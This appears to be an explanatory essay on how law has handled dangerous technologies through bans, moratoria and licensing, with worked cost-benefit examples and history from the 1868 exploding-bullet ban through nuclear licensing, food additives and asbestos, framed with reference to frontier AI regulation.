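# Bans and permits: how the law has dealt with dangerous technologies, and where frontier AI fits

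## What a ban is, what the alternative is, and when each makes sense

Governments can broadly either forbid a technology that can do serious harm or let people use it under conditions. Modern weapons bans began in 1868 with an agreement against small exploding bullets. Since then lawmakers have outlawed laser weapons designed to blind, heritable editing of the human genome in many countries, and certain kinds of biometric surveillance in the European Union. They have licensed nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops and new medicines, and allow most uses of artificial intelligence. Since 2023 the same choice has come up for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

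### From permission to prohibition

A ban, or prohibition, forbids making, holding, selling or using a whole category of thing. Officials don't weigh individual cases, so the ban applies equally to a careful laboratory with a good reason and a reckless one. A permit-and-mitigate regime allows the technology under conditions such as a licence, a safety standard, monitoring, a duty to report accidents, and liability for damage. Officials or courts then assess particular products and operators.

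A moratorium is a ban with an end date or a stated condition for lifting it. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) reviews twelve historical cases, from commercial whaling to research on dangerous viruses. It describes a moratorium as "intermediate between consent and prohibition" and notes that one can end in a full ban, free resumption of the activity, or resumption under controls.

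Actual laws fall all along this range. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment against "marine geoengineering", which means deliberately altering the ocean to counter climate change. The amendment is a ban with a narrow exception that lets governments issue permits for genuine research on fertilizing the ocean.

For seed companies waiting for a licence, the European Union's licensing system for genetically modified crops worked much like a ban for several years. In 1999 twelve member states, enough to block approvals, announced that they would suspend new authorizations until stricter rules on risk assessment, tracing and labelling were in place. The Union never officially had a moratorium, but the first approval under new rules did not come until April 2004.

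### What a ban must specify

A ban means little until it specifies which act is forbidden, how the technology is defined, what exceptions apply, how long the ban lasts and what the penalty is.

A law can ban research, production, possession, transfer, or use of a technology, and it can ban one without banning the others. A ban on use alone still permits stockpiles. A ban on production applies earlier, but enforcing it requires factory inspections. A ban on research applies earliest and affects the largest number of people who would do no harm. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight). The proposals differ mainly in which activities they would suspend. All of them cover large-scale deployment, the strictest would suspend even the smallest outdoor experiment,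 and a few are worded loosely enough that they might cover computer modelling.

A ban can define what it forbids by physical properties or by purpose, meaning what the makers designed or intended the thing to do. A purpose test is attractive for dual-use technology, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, but it requires inspectors to establish the makers' intent. Several of the climate proposals use such a test and offer little guidance on applying it. Physical definitions are easier to check but easy to get wrong. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, several American state legislatures wrote cloning bans whose wording also covered copying single cells or molecules, which is routine laboratory work, and in some cases the birth of identical twins.

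The exceptions to a ban determine how much of the technology's benefit is kept. They also let cheats who are caught with the banned material claim it was for research.

It is hard to set the length of a moratorium in advance, and the word "temporary" in a law is weak evidence of how long the law will last. Herzog and Parson list the options as a number of years, an outside event such as a set amount of warming, a vote of the participants, or some mixture. In 2023 the Overshoot Commission, an international panel on climate policy, recommended a moratorium on large-scale climate intervention with no time limit and only two general conditions for ending it, enough knowledge and an adequate system of governance. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) defends the vagueness, arguing that nobody can specify the conditions in advance. An article on the legal site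 Just Security warns that moratoria can be hard to end because people tend to remember them as stricter than they were. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity merely invited governments to "consider" guidance against climate engineering, and exempted some small-scale science, but even that text has gained a harsher reputation than its wording supports.

The penalties for breaking a rule depend largely on who adopted it. Scientists who agree on a rule among themselves can usually do little more than disapprove when one of them breaks it. A funding agency can withdraw money, and a state can fine or imprison violators. A treaty binds governments, so it generally doesn't apply to companies or laboratories until countries pass laws to enforce it.

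### Who has to prove what

Evidence about a new technology is scarce and costs money, so a great deal turns on who must supply it.

Where goods need no approval before sale, anyone who objects to a product must show that it is dangerous. In Europe, this burden falls in most cases on consumers and their associations, according to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the European Union's legal portal, EUR-Lex. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are the exceptions. They need prior approval, and legislators treat them as hazardous until businesses have done the scientific work to show otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Authorities may not approve such a substance, except for tests, while its risk to health is too uncertain to evaluate. The Commission was willing to place the burden of proof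 on producers of other products case by case, but declined to make that a general rule.

Under a ban, a firm cannot get a permit, however good its safety data are. Anyone who wants the technology has to persuade a legislature or a treaty conference to change the rule. If a moratorium expires on a set date, its supporters must win a renewal to keep it, whereas developers must demonstrate safety to end one that lasts until that is done. A licensing rule can also become a ban without anyone voting for one, if it requires proof of safety that no applicant can yet give.

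### A worked example

The Commission held that a total ban is sometimes out of proportion to the risk and sometimes "the sole possible response". It told officials to consider less restrictive measures that protect equally well, and to consider safer products. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of when each is true.

Suppose 100 people apply to use a technology. Ninety-five of the uses are benign and bring society a benefit of 1 each, and five are harmful and do L worth of harm each. A licensing body approves all the benign applications and stops 80% of the harmful ones, so one harmful use gets through and licensing yields 95 − L. A ban yields 0 because it prevents both the benefits and the harm. Licensing is therefore better than a ban when L is below 95, meaning that a single harmful use does less harm than the total benefit of all the benign ones.

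If the mix is reversed, with 10 benign applications and 90 harmful ones, the same body still catches 80% of the harmful ones, stopping 72 and letting 18 through. Licensing then yields 10 − 18L, so a ban is better once L exceeds about 0.56. A ban can therefore be better even when each harmful use does less harm than each benign use does good.

Substitutes, meaning other lawful ways to get most of the same benefit, matter about as much. If a substitute already supplies 90% of the benefit, the 95 good applications add only 9.5, so licensing yields 9.5 − L and the break-even value of L drops from 95 to 9.5. In general, licensing beats a ban while L < B(1 − r) / (H(1 − s)), where B and H are the numbers of benign and harmful applications, r is the share of the benefit available elsewhere, and s is the share of harmful applications stopped. If licensing stopped 50% of harmful applications in the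 original case instead of 80%, the break-even value of L would fall from 95 to 38.

The zero for the ban assumes that everybody obeys, which is a generous assumption. Suppose one of the five harmful applicants goes ahead illegally. The ban then yields −L, while licensing yields 95 − L and is better however large L is, provided that the people it refuses obey. If a fifth of those people also go ahead, licensing yields 95 − 1.8L, and the ban is better only when L exceeds about 119. Just Security raises the same problem with a climate-engineering moratorium, arguing that it may restrain only the parties already inclined to behave responsibly.

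### The value of waiting, and its price

The mix of good and bad uses, which the arithmetic takes as given, is usually unknown for a new technology, and some mistakes are permanent. The economists Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of an activity and justify some restriction on it, even if the decision-maker cares only about average outcomes.

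The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the point with a forest that its owners can keep or permanently clear for farming. Keeping the forest for two periods is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, deciding today to preserve the forest for good is worth 190, the average of 320 and 60. Waiting is worth 230, because the owners find out which forest they have, then keep the good one (320) or clear the poor one (140). Clearing immediately is therefore the right choice only if it brings in more than 230, rather than the 190 implied by a calculation that ignores the chance to learn. If the owners can't learn anything in the meantime, the 40 gained by waiting disappears.

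Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs one way. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) offers a more usable test, counting a change in society as practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the argument to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. There is some chance of a "disaster", the discovery that the technology has seriously harmful uses, after which some sectors can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. The best course is to adopt slowly, starting where the potential damage is smallest, and to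 speed up as confidence grows.

They assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years before it becomes apparent, and half of the exposed sectors stuck with the new technology. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. At 3.8%, it should take almost 60. The faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its output, while a short delay gives up little when the gains extend far into the future. These inputs are illustrative, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the timelines.

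In the model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman examine is a moratorium within a permissive regime, which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free to use it.

All of this assumes that society learns about the danger simply as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only in real use. Say a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 3 in each period it is used. With no learning, adoption makes sense only if the chance of harm is below one third. But if full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can then stop using it, adoption makes sense up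 to a chance of one half (ignoring discounting of future gains). A regulator who puts the chance of harm between one third and one half should therefore allow the technology, because of what its use would reveal. The case for early adoption is weaker when it cannot be undone, though Gans finds that some early use can still be worthwhile.

Gans was responding in part to the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to work out safety protocols. Whether anyone would learn anything from such a pause depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model can break into a computer network, but it would probably miss Acemoglu and Lensman's example of an irreversible mistake, in which language models used in secondary schools turn out to damage students' learning.

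Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning at once. They recommend a cap on how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period, with the regulator adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The developer may act freely below the cap but may never exceed it. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer knows or wants, and that, among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Going slowly also leaves time to develop protections. The proof assumes that the regulator has society's interests at heart and can work out the right cap from the information available, which would be difficult for a real agency to live up to.

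Waiting can also make a technology harder to control. The British historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* re-examines: early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to control it well, and by the time they do, people with a stake in it stand in the way. Entrenchment is the degree to which users, investors or armed forces already depend on a technology. The risk of entrenchment is the main argument for a pre-emptive ban, one adopted before the technology is in wide use. However, the dilemma does not always prevent effective control. The paper counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the successes of ordinary risk management, because engineers could build in several layers of protection and a fairly small number of competent organizations ran the equipment.

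### Eight features to look for

Between 2013 and 2026, researchers published studies, many of them about autonomous weapons, of why lawmakers ban some technologies and why some of those bans hold. Eight features recur in these studies. Several correspond to quantities in the worked example: the size of L, the share of the benefit available elsewhere, the licensing body's success rate, and the number of people who would break a ban. Moral objections don't fit into the calculation. Herzog and Parson found that people who think an activity is wrong in itself tend to regard risk assessment as irrelevant and to see no gain in compromise.

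1. How grave the harm could be, and whether anyone could undo it.
2. Whether harm is the purpose of the technology or a side effect of something useful.
3. Whether a substitute offers most of the same benefit.
4. Whether a clear boundary separates the forbidden thing from its lawful neighbours.
5. Whether outsiders can detect a breach.
6. How entrenched the technology already is.
7. Whether it offends a norm that people held before it arrived.
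8. Whether lawmakers distrust the available means of mitigation, such as licences, safeguards and the people who run them.

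## 1868 to 1925: the first weapons bans

The first type of weapon that governments banned by modern treaty was an exploding rifle bullet developed by the Russian army. The original version, introduced in 1863, exploded on hitting something hard, so that a marksman could blow up an ammunition wagon. By 1867 newer versions also exploded in softer targets, such as people and horses. The army issued only ten to each soldier, but officials feared that soldiers would fire them at people in the heat of battle. In 1868 Tsar Alexander II asked the other powers to give up such bullets.

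### Exploding bullets, 1868

The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, which delegates signed at St Petersburg that December, argues that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough to achieve it. A weapon that needlessly increases the suffering of disabled men, or makes their deaths inevitable, goes beyond that aim and is "contrary to the laws of humanity". An ordinary bullet already disables a soldier, so on this view an exploding one adds only further injury.

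Russia at first hoped to keep the bullets for use against wagons, either by banning only those that exploded in soft targets or by issuing them only to selected troops. The delegates eventually agreed to ban all explosive or incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes. The weight limit separated bullets from artillery shells, which remained lawful.

Most people involved thought the bullet had some use. It gave infantry more firepower without the cost of new rifles, and the inventor of the British version expected every army to adopt it. The British government worried more about the precedent a ban would set than about losing the bullet. Britain relied on money and engineering to make up for its small army, so any general limit on applying science to war would hurt it more than its rivals. When Prussia proposed extending the talks to other weapons, Britain agreed to discuss only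 the bullet.

Britain also secured a clause under which the ban applies only in wars between parties to the declaration and lapses if a non-party joins the war. The 1864 Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers had no such condition. The declaration had 19 parties, nearly all European, so it left armies free to fire exploding bullets at most of the world's people, including those European states were fighting in their colonies.

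Despite accusations that the ban had been broken in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, exploding bullets never came into general use. Major General John Ardagh, the head of British military intelligence, later argued that the ban had lasted because no army had made the bullet part of its tactics.

### Expanding bullets, 1899

Russia's next proposal was far more ambitious. Germany and Austria-Hungary had bought new quick-firing artillery that Russia could hardly afford to match, and in 1898 Tsar Nicholas II called for a conference on limiting armaments. The conference met at The Hague in 1899 and rejected most of what he wanted.

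*The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900), an account by a member of the American delegation, records that a ban on new high explosives failed by twelve votes to nine. On automatic rifles, nine states favoured a ban, six opposed it and six abstained. Russia was the only great power in favour. A proposal to freeze rifles at their existing type failed because nobody could define a "type" or say which improvements would amount to a new one.

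Three bans did pass. Two covered weapons that barely existed, gas shells and bombs dropped from balloons. The third covered expanding bullets, which Britain was using but most other powers at the conference were not.

The best-known expanding bullet was the dum-dum, named after the arsenal near Calcutta that made it. Its metal jacket left a little of the lead core bare at the tip, so the bullet expanded in the body. Ardagh, now a delegate, told the conference that Britain's new small-calibre rifle bullet couldn't reliably stop a charge. He said that a man hit five times in one of Britain's wars in India had walked to the English hospital to have his wounds dressed. Ardagh also argued that a "civilized" soldier lay down when shot but a "savage" kept coming. A Russian delegate called this distinction contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age.

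The medical evidence was weaker than the ban's supporters assumed. Much of it came from experiments at Tübingen with a bullet that had far more exposed lead than the dum-dum, and Ardagh complained that delegates were condemning the dum-dum for wounds made by a different bullet. British surgeons added that every modern rifle bullet did dreadful damage. The committee passed the ban by twenty votes to two, with Britain and the United States against.

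Colonial warfare can't have been Britain's whole reason for refusing. The army also wanted to keep the option of using expanding bullets in Europe. Holls relates that at a hotel in The Hague on July 8, the Dutch delegate van Karnebeek pointed out that the ban would bind its parties only in wars with one another, so Britain could go on using the bullets against everyone else. The British delegates still declined. Ardagh later wrote that he would have accepted the ban on those terms if there had been no doubts about whether the army's ordinary bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare".

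Britain gave way within eight years and joined the declaration in August 1907. Its generals still worried about meeting an enemy with better bullets, and wanted to sign only if everyone else did. But the army had an acceptable substitute in the fully jacketed bullet, and the dum-dum was damaging Britain's reputation. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, finds that almost no British newspaper defended the dum-dum during the Boer War of 1899–1902, and that the *Daily Mail* praised the government for going back to the older bullet.

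William Crozier, an American delegate, had instead proposed banning any bullet whose wounds exceeded what was needed to put a man out of action. Most delegates thought such a principle would be easier to evade and would lead to endless accusations, so they defined the banned bullets by their construction. Governments still disagree over the two approaches. As Chas reports, the United States never joined the declaration, and its military manual treats expanding bullets as unlawful only if they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury". Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, traces this test of purpose to an 1874 text against weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering. The English version of the 1899 rules, for no known reason, had "of a nature to cause", which shifts the focus from the designer's intentions to the wound.

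### Gas, 1899 to 1925

The delegates used a purpose test for gas as well. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* they agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. They needed the test to exempt ordinary explosive shells, which also give off fumes.

Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval officer and strategist, objected that nobody had developed such a shell, so nobody could show that it was inhumane or needlessly cruel. He said that people had always called new weapons barbarous and had always eventually adopted them. He cast the only vote against the ban, according to a US Army history in the Combined Arms Research Library.

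Mahan had identified a real difficulty with pre-emptive bans, but his argument would rule out any ban until the harm had been done. The other delegates could rely on custom as well as evidence. Custom already forbade poison in war, and the declaration applied that rule to a particular device, according to the notes in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. Agreement was also easier because no army considered gas essential.

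In the First World War, French troops fired tear gas from rifle grenades as early as August 1914, with very little effect, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops used no projectiles. They opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. In the House of Commons, Denman asked whether any convention forbade gas released without a projectile. The minister replied that the 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles, but that its drafters had "obviously" meant to prohibit the gas itself, however it was delivered (Hansard, 1915).

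Germany's enemies still cited the ban after Germany broke it. Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, reminded the House of Lords that Germany had signed it, as Papers Past's *Asphyxiating Gases* records, and the American press made the same point that June in the Literary Digest's *Moral Aspects of Asphyxiation* (1915). But Britain and France were soon using poison gas themselves.

By 1925 diplomats knew that gas had injured hundreds of thousands of soldiers without deciding the war. The Geneva Protocol of that year closed the loophole by forbidding the use in war of poisonous "or other gases", all similar liquids, materials and devices, and bacteriological weapons. But it left states free to make and store these weapons, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which in practice reduced the ban to a promise not to use gas first. Governments evidently still valued the protocol.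 Although Italy broke it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, the main powers in Europe largely avoided using gas in battle in the Second World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 finally banned the production and possession of chemical weapons and gave inspectors the power to check.

The protocol is only about 350 words long, and it applied well to later inventions. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026) attributes this to the difference between general and vague wording. The general word "gas" plainly covers a newly invented gas, whereas "needless cruelty" is so vague that a government can always argue its new weapon doesn't qualify. A detailed list has the opposite weakness, because it allows anything it leaves out.

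Canfil tested the idea on 450 national security lawyers, who wrote opinions on whether a treaty covered an imaginary new technology. The experiment varied the treaty's wording, how novel the technology was, and whether the client was a government that wanted a permissive answer. General wording made the lawyers more likely to choose the restrictive reading, even when the technology was unprecedented and the client wanted the opposite. They were partly responding to the wording and partly trying to keep the client from looking like a lawbreaker. Writing an opinion for a contest is different from making a decision in wartime, but the result fits the history of gas, where the narrow 1899 text gave Germany an excuse that the 1925 text would not have.

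### Bombing from the air

According to the historian Elena Kempf, the early bans had two grounds: the suffering of soldiers, and the prospect of weapons that could wreck worldwide systems such as shipping or destroy whole cities. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute summarizes her research in *Humanitarian Calculus*.

In 1899 a subcommittee at The Hague voted for a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Crozier persuaded the full committee to cut the ban to five years. Holls explains that delegates objected to balloons because they were inaccurate and would hit people uninvolved in the fighting. A more accurate machine might remove that objection, and a short ban would leave countries free to use one after it expired.

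The five-year ban had expired by the second Hague conference, in 1907. Delegates drafted a renewal to last until the end of a third conference. France, Germany and Italy, which had all made progress in aviation, opposed it, and too few major powers ratified it for it to matter. Britain, which had rejected the original ban, supported the renewal because it feared that aircraft would undermine its navy. Scott (1915), in *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907*, was still discussing when the third conference ought to meet. Everyone ignored the moratorium, which never reached its stated end because the third conference never met.

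An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. By 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. In 1923 a commission of jurists drew up rules against bombing to terrorize civilians, but no government adopted them. At the disarmament conference of 1932–34 the United States proposed abolishing bombers, and the plan failed partly because a country could convert its civil aircraft into bombers.

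A 2025 study in the journal *International Affairs* nevertheless argues that early bans are worth having even when they fail. It compares three attempts to regulate weapons before armies had used them widely: explosive bullets, bombing from the air, and the blinding lasers that states outlawed in 1995. Moral and military motives shaped all three. Weapons that look cruel and not very useful are the easiest to ban, but the study finds that countries can also support banning a useful weapon if they expect a rival to gain more from it. Britain suspected its opponents of this motive in the dispute over the dum-dum bullet, and acted on the same motive over aircraft in 1907. Because an untried weapon has no victims, campaigners link it to an older one that people already condemn.

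The study argues more broadly that even a failed ban leaves behind definitions, precedents and expectations that later negotiators build on. The documents support this for bullets and gas. Before the 1899 conference, members of Parliament asked whether the dum-dum violated the St Petersburg declaration. It didn't, because it did not explode, but the government found it much harder to deny that the bullet violated the declaration's spirit. The 1899 gas declaration cites St Petersburg in its opening lines, and the 1925 protocol later corrected flaws in the gas declaration.

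City bombing is the hardest case for the claim, though some evidence supports it. The 1907 conference extended the existing ban on attacking undefended towns to bombardment "by whatever means", which brought aircraft under a permanent rule. In 1915 France felt obliged to justify bombing German factories by saying that they made poison gas. The League of Nations invoked the unratified rules of 1923 when it condemned air raids in Spain and China, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States finally agreed on detailed rules for air attacks in 1977.

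The 1977 rules came 78 years after the balloon ban, and after the bombing of Guernica, London, Dresden and Tokyo. It is also hard to tell how much the early texts contributed. People disliked bombing from the air long before there was a law against it (Napoleon reportedly thought military balloons ungentlemanly), and the destruction of the Second World War might have produced the 1977 rules without any help from 1899. The study's standard is also so loose that almost no ban can count as a failure, because any later rule counts in favour of an early ban and the absence of one means only that the process isn't finished.

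Better rules don't guarantee better conduct either. *Ending the Normalisation of Civilian Harm from Explosive Weapons* (Boillot, 2025) describes a sharp rise in civilian deaths and injuries from the bombing and shelling of towns, and blames it largely on combatants' disregard for existing law.

The timing of the air ban may have been as much of a problem as its wording. The political scientist Neil Renic, writing about autonomous weapons, suggests that the best chance of controlling a weapon comes when a battle-ready version is expected soon, because the danger then seems real. Aircraft were at about that stage in 1907, but by then their military advantages seemed real too, and the countries closest to gaining them voted against the ban.

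## 1954 to 2026: nuclear power, food additives, asbestos and ozone-depleting chemicals

A manufacturer can't opt out of its own country's laws the way a country can refuse to sign a disarmament treaty. In the United States, however, it can challenge a ban in court, and judges have had almost as much say as legislators over which bans survive.

### How a reactor gets a licence

Before 1954, American law let only the government own nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the business to licensed private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission both issued the licences and promoted the industry. Congress later separated the two jobs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975.

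Under the original procedure, a company needs two approvals to build and run a nuclear plant. It first submits a preliminary design, an analysis of possible accidents at the chosen site, and an environmental report. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the documents, a standing committee of experts gives a separate opinion, and a licensing board holds a public hearing, which opponents can join. If the plan passes, the company gets a construction permit. During construction it submits the final design and its emergency plans for a second review. It can load fuel only once it has an operating licence. The licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. Inspectors work at every plant, operators must report faults, and the NRC can order changes or a shutdown.

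A company could therefore spend billions on a plant before knowing whether it would be allowed to operate. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost nearly $6 billion. In 1983 the county government decided that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC granted a full operating licence in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed to close the plant, which never went into commercial service.

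That same year the NRC introduced a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. A company can use a design and a site that the NRC has already approved, and the finished plant must pass tests set in advance.

### Did licensing amount to a ban?

Some people think this system stopped nuclear power in the United States as effectively as a ban. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on whether societies can halt a technology, argues that the NRC kept tightening its rules until new plants became uneconomical. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s.

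The essay says that the country built no new plants between 1978 and 2023, but acknowledges in a footnote that this isn't quite fair, because the period runs from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. Utilities finished dozens of reactors in the 1980s. But they eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and then ordered none for about 30 years.

Regulation made nuclear plants more expensive. Safety rules multiplied during the 1970s, and again after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so builders had to redo work on half-finished plants. The delays also raised costs because interest rates were high. At 12% interest, a debt of $1 billion grows to about $1.8 billion in five years and $3.1 billion in ten.

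But reactor orders had collapsed well before Three Mile Island, from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975. The oil crisis had slowed the growth in demand for electricity, so utilities needed fewer new power stations of any kind. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT attributed more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as engineering and supervision, rather than reactor hardware. Regulators were still partly responsible, since some of those engineers and supervisors were there to satisfy the NRC.

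The record since utilities began applying for licences again is better evidence. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC approved 14 new reactors at eight sites. Utilities have finished two of them, both at Vogtle in Georgia, at a cost of about $35 billion against an original estimate of $14 billion. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Utilities had permission to build the rest but chose not to start most of them, because natural gas was cheap and they feared overruns like Vogtle's.

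So licensing was one cause among several, and probably a large one for plants under construction in the 1970s. It may also have discouraged some companies from applying. AI Impacts suggests that American rules held back nuclear research worldwide, but those rules didn't stop France, South Korea and China from building large fleets of reactors.

Expensive permission still differs in practice from a ban. If electricity prices rise or building gets cheaper, an American company can apply for a licence under existing law, and an executive order in May 2025 directed the NRC to decide on such applications within 18 months. In Germany, where the law forced the last three reactors to close in April 2023, a company would first need parliament to change the law. Since 1976, California has had a moratorium on building new plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of the waste permanently.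 The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983 because the state had justified it on economic grounds rather than on nuclear safety, which only the federal government may regulate. The United States still has no permanent repository for used reactor fuel.

### Forbidden bombs, inspected reactors

Reactors make plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, but keep the right to civil nuclear power. They let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Several proposed treaties on advanced AI borrow the treaty's combination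 of a ban and inspections.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, but a device for digging a harbour is physically a bomb, so the drafters did not distinguish between nuclear explosives by purpose. India, which never joined the treaty, called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a "peaceful" explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

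Purpose does matter for materials and equipment, and the IAEA tries to establish it by accounting for nuclear material. Governments declare how much they have and where it is. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA plans its inspections around the amount it considers necessary for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect within about a month if that much unirradiated, weapons-usable material goes missing.

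Civilian and military uses are hardest to separate at the enrichment stage. Enriching natural uranium to the 4% or so of uranium-235 that many reactors need takes about two thirds of the work of enriching it to the 90% typical of a bomb. A country with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel and its own enrichment plant is therefore most of the way to bomb-grade uranium without having broken any rule. The IAEA can also miss sites that a government doesn't declare. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi weapons programme, the agency drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

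President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens could have built or acquired them, but only ten did, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal, according to Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only partly responsible for this restraint, because American security guarantees also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb. The treaty failed to stop North Korea, which joined it, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Vermeer judges that Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civil nuclear technology abroad, probably sped up the spread of weapons, even though it also produced much of the inspection system.

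### Additives that cause cancer

In 1958 Congress required food manufacturers to show that a new additive was safe before selling it. This permit system included a ban, the Delaney clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York. The clause forbids regulators to treat an additive as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", regardless of the dose or the additive's benefits. Congress extended the rule to colourings in 1960.

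The rule made sense when scientists had no good way to work out a safe dose of a carcinogen. But it became stricter, though its wording stayed the same, because chemists learned to detect traces in parts per billion and laboratories tested more substances on animals. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to approve two cosmetic dyes whose risks it considered trivial. It estimated that one of them would cause cancer in at most one person in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the clause had no exception for trivial risks.

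Congress itself made an exception to the clause when a popular product had no substitute. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. The agency had already banned cyclamate, so Americans would have been left with no artificial sweetener, and diabetics and dieters protested. Congress suspended the ban for 18 months, required a warning label, and kept renewing the suspension. Researchers later found that the tumours arose through a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

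The clause sometimes kept safer pesticides off the market. Regulators could weigh risks against benefits for residues on raw tomatoes, but the clause applied if a residue became more concentrated when the tomatoes were made into ketchup. In 1987 a committee of the National Research Council warned that the clause could block new pesticides that were less dangerous than those already in use. After a court ordered strict enforcement in 1992, farmers and food companies faced losing many common pesticides. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, usually with an extra tenfold safety margin for children. The House of Representatives passed the change unanimously.

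The clause still covers additives and colourings, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to ban Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye, from food and medicines that people swallow. Male rats given high doses had developed thyroid tumours. The FDA said that the dye causes cancer in rats through a hormonal process that doesn't occur in humans, and that the evidence didn't show a danger to people, but it banned the dye because the law required it to. Food companies have until January 2027 to comply.

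Yet the FDA had banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990 because of the same rat studies. It stayed in sweets for another 35 years, until consumer groups petitioned for its removal. Even when a rule dictates what officials must decide, they can still have considerable discretion over when to decide it.

### Asbestos and the search for something milder

Asbestos was much more dangerous than Red No. 3, but it was regulated under a different law. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a range of measures, from warning labels to total bans, but required it to use the "least burdensome" one that gave adequate protection.

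The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979 and reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages timed partly according to how soon substitutes would be ready. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives counted for less than present ones, and would cost $450–800 million.

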